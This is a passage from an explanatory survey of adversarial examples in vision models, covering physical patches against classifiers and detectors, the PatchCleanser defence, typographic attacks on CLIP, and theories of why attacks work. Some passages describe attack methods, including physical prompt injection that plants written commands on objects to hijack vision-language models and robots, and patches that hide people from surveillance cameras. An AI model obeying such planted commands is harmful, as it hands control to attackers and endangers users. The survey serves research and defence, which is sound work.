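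When they optimised a patch for one picture and one position, moving it by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original label. So they picked a random picture and position at each step, much as Brown and colleagues had done. They made patches for 14 target classes and pasted them into the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures. When the patches were limited to valid pixel values, Inception v3 gave the target label 74.1% of the time. Success depended heavily on the target, with "baseball" easy and "volcano" hard, perhaps because a volcano's overall shape matters more than its local detail.

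To test salience, the researchers adjusted each misclassified picture along the gradient, over the whole picture, until the original label returned. They then looked for the 42 by 42 window where this correction had changed the pixels most. They expected this window to usually overlap the patch if the patch dominated the network's decision. For patches with valid pixel values, the two overlapped in 0.6% of cases when windows were ranked by their largest single change, and in 5.4% when they were ranked by total change. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time.

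Karmon and colleagues concluded that the patch is not especially salient to the network, but their test used gradients, which measure the effect of a small further change rather than how much an area already contributes to the score. In a linear classifier, a white pixel and a black pixel with equal weights have the same gradient, even though only the white one adds to the score. A patch could therefore supply most of the evidence for "toaster" even if the quickest way to correct the label were to change pixels elsewhere. The patch must cause the wrong label, since nothing else in the image has changed. Still, the result suggests that a defender can't rely on gradients to find a patch.

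### Patches against object detectors

Brown and colleagues predicted from the salience explanation that an object detector would label a toaster patch "toaster" and still find everything else in the scene. A detector can report many objects at once, so the objects don't have to compete for a single label.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, made a patch that disrupts detection across the whole picture without touching the objects. They attacked YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, on photographs of 416 by 416 pixels. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels a side, or 4% to 8% of the picture. They optimised it in a similar way to Brown and colleagues, but they raised the detector's loss on the real objects instead of seeking a label for the patch.

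The usual measure of a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. It also depends on the minimum confidence for reporting a box. The table gives mAP at three confidence thresholds, with patches at random positions, and includes DPatch, an earlier attack that trains the detector to classify the patch as an object.

| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
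|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

Lee and Kolter summarise this as a drop from 55.4% to single digits, but those figures come from different thresholds. At the same threshold, the patch removes between 75% and 82% of the original score.

The table shows a much smaller effect for DPatch than was originally reported. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) repeats the original claim that DPatch cut YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%. But Lee and Kolter point out that DPatch's developers did not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so their patches could not exist as real images. The figures in the table are for DPatch with that limit applied.

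DPatch behaves much as Brown and colleagues predicted. The detector often reports the patch with high confidence and still finds the other objects. Their prediction therefore seems reasonable for a patch designed only to look like a particular object, but it fails when the attacker optimises the patch against everything else in the scene.

Larger patches also work better against detectors. In *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels succeeded less than half the time, while patches of 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the picture, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers compared each patch with a white square of the same size, so covering objects doesn't fully explain the result. They used only eight test pictures for this comparison.

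Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam. It stopped the detector from finding nearby objects, including moving ones, but worked less well on distant objects. When they put the patch to one side of the scene, they had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and it still failed to hide objects that the detector had detected with enough confidence.

A patch can also hide the person who carries it. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a piece of cardboard about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body. People are a harder target than stop signs because they vary more in clothing, size and pose, so the team optimised the patch on photographs of many people. They also added terms for printable colours and smooth patterns, like those in the eyeglass attack.

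The team attacked YOLOv2, a detector that gives each possible box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a separate score for each class. They tried lowering the objectness score, the "person" score, or the product of the two. They then pasted the patches digitally onto people in test photographs and measured how many of those people the detector still found.

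| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is true by definition because the team counted only people YOLOv2 had already detected. The noise patch is the fairer comparison because covering part of a body with any pattern hides some people from the detector.

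One patch made by lowering the product of both scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. So a patch that the detector recognises as an object can still hide the person behind it. Thys and colleagues report that the printed patch worked "quite well" on video if the person held it in the right position, but they give no success rate. Their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

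### Why norm-limited defences don't cover patches

Most of the defences described so far assume a limit on how much each pixel, or the whole picture, may change, and a patch easily exceeds it. The standard ImageNet test allows each value to change by 4/255, whereas a patch can turn a black pixel white, a change 64 times as large. A patch also changes the picture much more in total, as measured by the ℓ2 norm. Changing the values in a 32 by 32 patch by 0.5 on average gives a norm of at least 27.7, while changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 4/255 gives only 6.1.

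The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, seems a better fit for patches, but a limit of 1,024 pixels would also let the attacker scatter them across the picture. In a patch, the changed pixels are next to one another, so a defence can remove them all by covering one small area.

### PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presented a certified defence based on this idea, which works with any classifier and doesn't require the patch's location. The defender first chooses a set of square masks so that at least one will cover the whole of a patch of the expected size, wherever it lies. For a patch p pixels wide and masks spaced s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 picture, a grid of 36 masks is enough, each 64 by 64 pixels and spaced at most 33 pixels apart.

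PatchCleanser then classifies a picture in two rounds:

1. Classify 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one and add every mask in turn as a second mask.
3. If one of those copies keeps its label under every second mask, return that label.
4. If none does, return the most common label from the first round.

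The guarantee applies to a picture if the classifier labels the unpatched version correctly under every pair of masks. There are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks covers it, and the classifier labels that copy correctly because it contains only original pixels. The first-round labels therefore can't all agree on a wrong answer.

Even an attacker who knows every detail of the defence can't change its answer. The second round rules out a wrong minority label, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the minority label is correct, the copy whose first mask covers the patch keeps that label under every second mask, so the defence returns it.

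With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture was 62.1%. The best earlier certified defence had 54.6% and 26.0% on the same two measures. With a ResNet-50, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 53.0%, so the transformer worked better with the masks.

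The table shows how the transformer's certified accuracy depends on what the attacker can do. The last two figures come from a sample of 500 images.

| Patch the attacker may use | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
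| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The toaster patch must cover about 10% of the picture to succeed reliably, and PatchCleanser can certify fewer than half of the images against a patch that size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the patch may still fail on some of the other images.

The defender must also choose the largest patch size and the permitted shapes in advance. Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating the size lowers certified accuracy gradually, but underestimating it removes the guarantee. This choice is difficult with a real sticker because the sticker covers more of the picture as the camera approaches.

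The defence is also slow. It took 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks, and a version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. Certification also requires the correct label, so it measures performance on a test set and can't guarantee that the prediction for a new picture is correct. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, when pictures may already contain a patch.

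Masking fails when the important detail is small. One mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, which makes the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The defence certified only 4.8% of images with a normally trained ResNet-50, and none of the 651 speed-limit images with a smaller network.

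Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence switched on fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The gain was large partly because the baseline was weak. Xiang and colleagues had also trained their networks on partly covered pictures, but the baseline here was trained only on complete ones.

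The team also tested PatchCleanser on signs with digital patches optimised against the undefended network. With it, accuracy was 74.6% for the normally trained network and 85.7% for the retrained one. The normally trained network scored 76.6% without the defence, so PatchCleanser slightly reduced its accuracy.

### Handwritten labels that mislead CLIP

An attacker doesn't need to optimise a patch if the classifier recognises written words. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that written words could change the labels assigned by CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. For example, CLIP classified a picture of an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it.

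OpenAI, which developed CLIP, traced such errors to units that respond to an idea in several forms. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP label it "piggy bank". OpenAI calls this a typographic attack and compares it to the adversarial patch, except that it requires only pen and paper.

The picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and the test allows only one label, so the iPod label doesn't prove that CLIP misidentified the apple as a music player. Brown and colleagues had attributed their patch's success to the same kind of restriction. Even so, the object in the picture is still an apple, and a system that sorts products by CLIP label would put it in the wrong place.

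Later researchers have tried to make CLIP less sensitive to text without retraining it. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports an improvement of up to 19.6% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading words added to the pictures, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high.

Models that follow instructions have a related weakness. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put written commands on physical objects in the model's view. The attacker needs no access to the model but has to choose wording that the model reads easily and a place where it is likely to have an effect. The highest success rate was 98% in tests of ten models on question answering, planning and navigation, in both simulated and real settings.

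### Patches on multimodal models and robots

Optimised patches also work on the large vision transformers inside many multimodal models. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a single patch for infrared cameras, tested on two CLIP-type encoders. In the published examples, the encoders labelled people "zebra", "giraffe" or "frisbee", several times with a probability above 80%. The researchers also tested whether the patch disrupted captions and answers to questions about the pictures.

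*InfraQR* (2026) moves the patch to the edge of an infrared picture, away from the person or object. The paper optimises the patch on public CLIP-type encoders, then tests it on captioning and question-answering models without access to their internals. The attack is digital, so it doesn't have to work through a real infrared camera, which records heat rather than printed colour.

With robots, the attacker wants to change an action instead of a label. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) targets vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The attacker optimises one patch over many scenes so that the robot makes a chosen movement whenever the patch is visible. The black-box version of the attack needs only the robot's predicted actions.

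It is still hard to tell how well a patch that works digitally will work when printed. Brown and colleagues, Lee and Kolter, and Thys and colleagues all showed printed patches working on camera, but they measured success rates only for digital ones. Saxena and colleagues left physical stickers for future work. A fair comparison would use the same patch, network and scenes in the digital and printed tests, and report the results by distance and angle, as the road-sign researchers did in 2017.

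## 2018 onwards: what the attacks show about learned features

The linear explanation of 2014 left open which patterns in a picture the gradient highlights. From 2018, researchers investigated this by studying the geometry of the data, the patterns in datasets and the way networks store what they learn.

### Errors close to almost every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, argued that when data has many dimensions, for any classifier, most inputs can be close to a misclassified one even if the classifier gets 99% of inputs right.

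"Adversarial Spheres" (2018) studied an artificial problem that could be analysed exactly. The inputs are points spread evenly over two n-dimensional spheres centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere each point is on. With n = 500, the researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points.

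They then ran a version of PGD that stays on the sphere, so every point it tries is a valid input with a known correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 such random points was 1.25 apart.

For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

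Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, about 2.33 for p = 99%. The proof has three steps:

1. Of all the error regions with a given area, the one furthest from the average point is a round cap at one pole of the sphere.
2. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to the equator, at a typical height of only 1/√n. A cap that holds 1% of the area must therefore reach down to a height of about 2.33/√n.
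3. The average point is near the equator, so it is only about that far from the cap.

With a 1% error rate, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. The limit rises slowly as the error rate falls, and doubling it in 500 dimensions requires an error rate of less than 2 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained three quite different networks on between 1,000 and an unlimited number of points, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit.

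The theorem doesn't make adversarial examples unavoidable, because a classifier with no errors has none. One of the three networks, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the range needed for perfection. The researchers then started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. Training minimizes average loss, which can be low even when a network gets a few rare points badly wrong.

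The theorem's main assumption is that the data spread equally in every direction, which isn't true of natural images. Most of the variation in MNIST lies along about 100 of its 784 directions. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away on average, so no theorem based only on the error rate can prove that errors on MNIST must be closer than that. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had a measured distance of only 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but a distance of about 5.0. Both distances come from attacks, so the true ones may be smaller, but the difference is too large for the error rate alone to explain.

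*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its bounds also depend on how the data are distributed. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

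E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has done the worst that the perturbation limit allows:

E[min over r of y·f(x + r)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature helps predict the label of a natural picture, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including one no person would notice.

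A small example shows why a network would rely on such a feature. Suppose each picture has two independent measurements, which average 1 and 0.1 for dogs and −1 and −0.1 for cats, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Either measurement alone classifies 84% of pictures correctly. The best classifier adds the first measurement to ten times the second and gets 92% right. But an attacker can move an average dog to this classifier's boundary with a change of 0.2, almost all of it in the second measurement. The attacker would need a change of 1, five times as large, if the classifier used only the first measurement.

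The second measurement resembles the low-variance directions in Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account. In that account, overfitting tilts the boundary, so the tilt doesn't help classify new pictures, whereas here it does.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain useful information of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary network on a standard dataset.
2. Take each training picture and choose a wrong class for it.
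3. Use PGD to perturb the picture slightly until the network gives it that class.
4. Relabel the picture with the wrong class. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now have the label "deer".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled pictures only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing useful from them. The researchers chose the wrong class in two ways. In the random-label version, they picked it at random for each picture. In the fixed-label version, they used the next class in the list, so all cats became "deer" and all birds became "cat". They limited the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary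 test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The fixed-label result is more impressive, despite its lower accuracy, because every picture labelled "deer" in that training set shows a cat. A network that learned what the animals look like would therefore call an ordinary cat "deer" and score close to zero. The new network can reach 43.7% only by using something in the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of the right class.

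The same idea could explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to find the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. This is only a correlation across five designs, but it is what the explanation predicts.

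### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to repeat and criticise the work. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two of the critics, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling experiment with their own code. The disagreement was therefore about how to interpret the experiment's result.

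Goh thought that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. An attack that pushes a cat towards "frog" could make it very slightly greener, and if the labels are random, a network can learn even a slight link between green and "frog". In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), he trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. After training on random labels, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set, well above the 10% expected from guessing. After training on fixed labels, it scored only 6.8%, so his test found no leakage that would explain the fixed-label result. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the original paper's result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share than he suggests.

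Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, along with the wrong labels it gave them. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on the real test set. In another experiment, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of MNIST digits.

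Wallace concluded that a trained network's wrong labels leak information about that network, and that the relabelling experiment is an example of this. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the leaked information must be features that work on real pictures, which was their original claim. For example, if a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog", a new network trained on that label still learns that frogs are often on green backgrounds.

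*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), the most important reply, shows that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran changed the attack so that each step pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. This removes the features the networks share from the perturbation and leaves the quirks of the attacked network. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with both the standard and the modified perturbations. "Shifted labels" in the table means that the new network learned from the visible content of its training pictures, so it calls an ordinary cat "deer".

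| Perturbation | Transfer to a new network | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack still fooled its target about 99% of the time, but its perturbations hardly transferred, and the new network learned almost nothing from them about the correct classes. As Ilyas and colleagues pointed out, this supports the link between transfer and useful features. It also shows that an attacker doesn't need such features. In the PGD rows, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation under ℓ∞, so a network doesn't always rely on non-robust features when they conflict with the visible content.

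Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features. Each picture is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two colours and resist very large perturbations. But once a ResNet-18 had memorised the wrong labels in training, a perturbation of 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), changed its prediction on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had memorised those labels, so overfitting alone causes the vulnerability in this case.

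Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset is the only cause. They still claim that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because some useful features are also fragile, but this is a weaker claim than the title of their original paper suggests.

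Later papers have tried to find out what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small details that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless regularities in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) follows Nakkiran in separating adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular set of weights.

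### Texture and shape

Some of the features that networks prefer are visible to people. Nguyen and colleagues had suspected since 2014 that networks recognise local detail rather than whole objects. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combine the local detail of one object with the overall shape of another. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to give a cat's outline an elephant's skin.

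A standard ResNet-50 labelled a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, which people tend to identify by its shape, the network's top three labels were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%). That left about 0.1% for all other labels, including every kind of cat.

The network's preference for texture over shape comes more from the training images than from its design. When researchers trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on a version of ImageNet redrawn in many styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the network learned to rely on shape.

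The paper's title says that a stronger shape bias also improves robustness, but this refers to distortions such as noise, and Ilyas and colleagues describe it as an improvement on certain corruptions. The same gain shouldn't be expected against an attacker, because random distortions aren't aimed at a network's weak directions. A network can improve on one kind of test while getting worse on the other. Adversarial training, for instance, can lower accuracy on foggy or low-contrast pictures. Texture and non-robustness are also different properties. An attacker can't remove the texture of elephant skin from a photograph with a change that nobody sees, and a network that relied on shape could still detect edges in a way that small changes would disrupt.

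### Pictures rebuilt from robust networks

If adversarial training stops a network from using fragile patterns, the features it has left should make more sense to people. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding pictures from what a network records about them. They fed a training picture x into a network and noted the outputs of the last layer before the logits, g(x). Then they started from random noise, z, and adjusted its pixels to solve

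minimise ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂

The rebuilt picture z has nearly the same representation as the original x at one layer of the network. Rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures resembled the originals when the network was adversarially trained, but not when it was trained in the ordinary way. An ordinary network can therefore represent very different pictures in nearly the same way at that layer.

The researchers also rebuilt the whole training set, starting each picture from another training picture chosen at random. They gave each rebuilt picture the label of the picture it replaced, then trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples.

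| Training | Accuracy, no attack | ℓ2 limit 0.25 | ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary training does not produce a fragile network on every dataset. The researchers also tried longer attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a Carlini and Wagner loss, but accuracy fell by no more than two points.

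The experiment has limitations. Making the pictures requires training a robust network first, so the method doesn't save computation. The new network keeps less than a third of the robust network's accuracy at the larger limit. The resemblance between the rebuilt pictures and the originals is also judged by eye.

Robust training changes gradients in a similar way. An ordinary network's gradient with respect to the pixels usually looks like static, while a robust network's tends to follow recognisable parts of the object. Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a theorem about two bell-shaped clouds of data, in which robust training treats the data as if they varied more in every direction than they do. In the example with dogs and cats, the ordinary classifier's gradient is (1, 10), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the direction from the average cat to the average dog. Adding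 1 to both variances raises the similarity above 0.99, so a change along the gradient turns an average cat into something close to an average dog.

Style transfer gave another sign of the same difference. It works well with VGG networks but usually fails with a ResNet, and Reiichiro Nakano reported in the *Distill* discussion that it works with an adversarially trained ResNet. Overall robustness can't be the only reason, because VGG and AlexNet are not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet. But Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors found that the early layers of VGG and AlexNet were nearly as hard to disturb as those of the robust ResNet, and that style transfer worked best with such layers. The evidence comes from a handful of networks, and success was again judged by how the pictures look.

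### Do the perturbations affect people?

If networks and people share some features, perturbations made for networks might influence people too. The studies of fooling images disagreed about how well people can guess a network's label. Zhou and Firestone found agreement between people and networks on fooling images, altered digits and photographs of 3D objects. Dujmović and colleagues found that people seldom agreed with the network, even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label.

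Guessing how a machine will label a picture doesn't mean a person has been fooled by it. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, conclude that faint perturbations to ordinary photographs do influence what people see. The effect is much weaker than it is on networks. In their example, a network goes from recognising an elephant to confidently calling it a clock, while a person might dismiss the same change as a flaw in the image. An influence on people would suggest that the perturbations contain something related to the target class, as the non-robust features account predicts, but it wouldn't show that people and networks use that information in the same way.

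### Superposition

The most recent explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 512 outputs can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to store many more features. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for example, sorts images into 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. A network can fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, where switching on one feature also switches on its neighbours a little.

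Interference between overlapping features stays small on natural pictures because few features are active at once. An attacker can deliberately make it add up by changing many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each change raises "ostrich" by only 0.005, but together they raise it by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation of 2014, with features in place of pixels.

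Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each is rarely active, so the researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally went with greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The arrangement of the features therefore matters as well as the amount of superposition.

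In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features that the toy networks stored per hidden unit. Average interference was about half as large after training in the networks compared. Effects in both directions are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation alone, though only for toy networks.

Nobody can count the features in a real network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few features at a time, on networks that had been through different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, as they would if those networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of another explanation, but adversarial training might also make a network discard detail, which would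 leave the autoencoder with less to rebuild. They also couldn't change the superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changed as a result.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attack itself. In their artificial task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers can therefore recalculate the correct answer after an attack and check that only the network's answer has changed. The network multiplies the input by a matrix W to compress it, and then scores each class c with a vector w_c. To move an input from class j to class k, the best perturbation is proportional to

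Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

This changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between j and k, including classes unrelated to either. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes stored in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random perturbations. The close match is not very surprising, because the network is linear. The formula is therefore the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

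The results on transfer are a better test. Patterns in the training data affect how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data should have similar interference and weaknesses. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image datasets, with a narrow layer before the logits to force superposition, and report that successful attacks had the structure they predicted. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

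### Which explanations can both be true

Non-robust features and superposition are compatible explanations, because the first describes patterns in the data and the second describes how a network stores them. A network could learn a faint but useful pattern and store it in a direction that overlaps with others. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition could explain the relabelling experiment, since a perturbation would contain a mixture of interfering but useful features, but they haven't tested this. Both accounts attribute transfer to similarities in what different networks learn from the same data.

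They conflict if superposition is claimed to be the main cause of adversarial examples, a possibility that Gorton and Lewis take seriously. FGSM fools a linear classifier on nearly every MNIST digit, although that classifier has no hidden layer where extra features could be superposed. The two-measurement example has no superposition either, and its decision boundary is still close to the data.

The useful-features and overfitting explanations can't both be right about the same perturbation, because it either helps to classify new pictures or it doesn't, but they can be right about different ones. On CIFAR-10, standard PGD mostly finds perturbations that help, while Nakkiran's attack finds ones that don't. Boundary tilting could therefore still be one cause among several, but these results rule out Tanay and Griffin's hope that less overfitting would remove the problem.

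All of these are consistent with the weak form of the geometric argument, that errors can easily lie close to correctly classified images when the inputs have many dimensions. The strong form, that the error rate alone determines how close they lie, conflicts with results on MNIST, where adversarial training moved the errors further away while making them more common.
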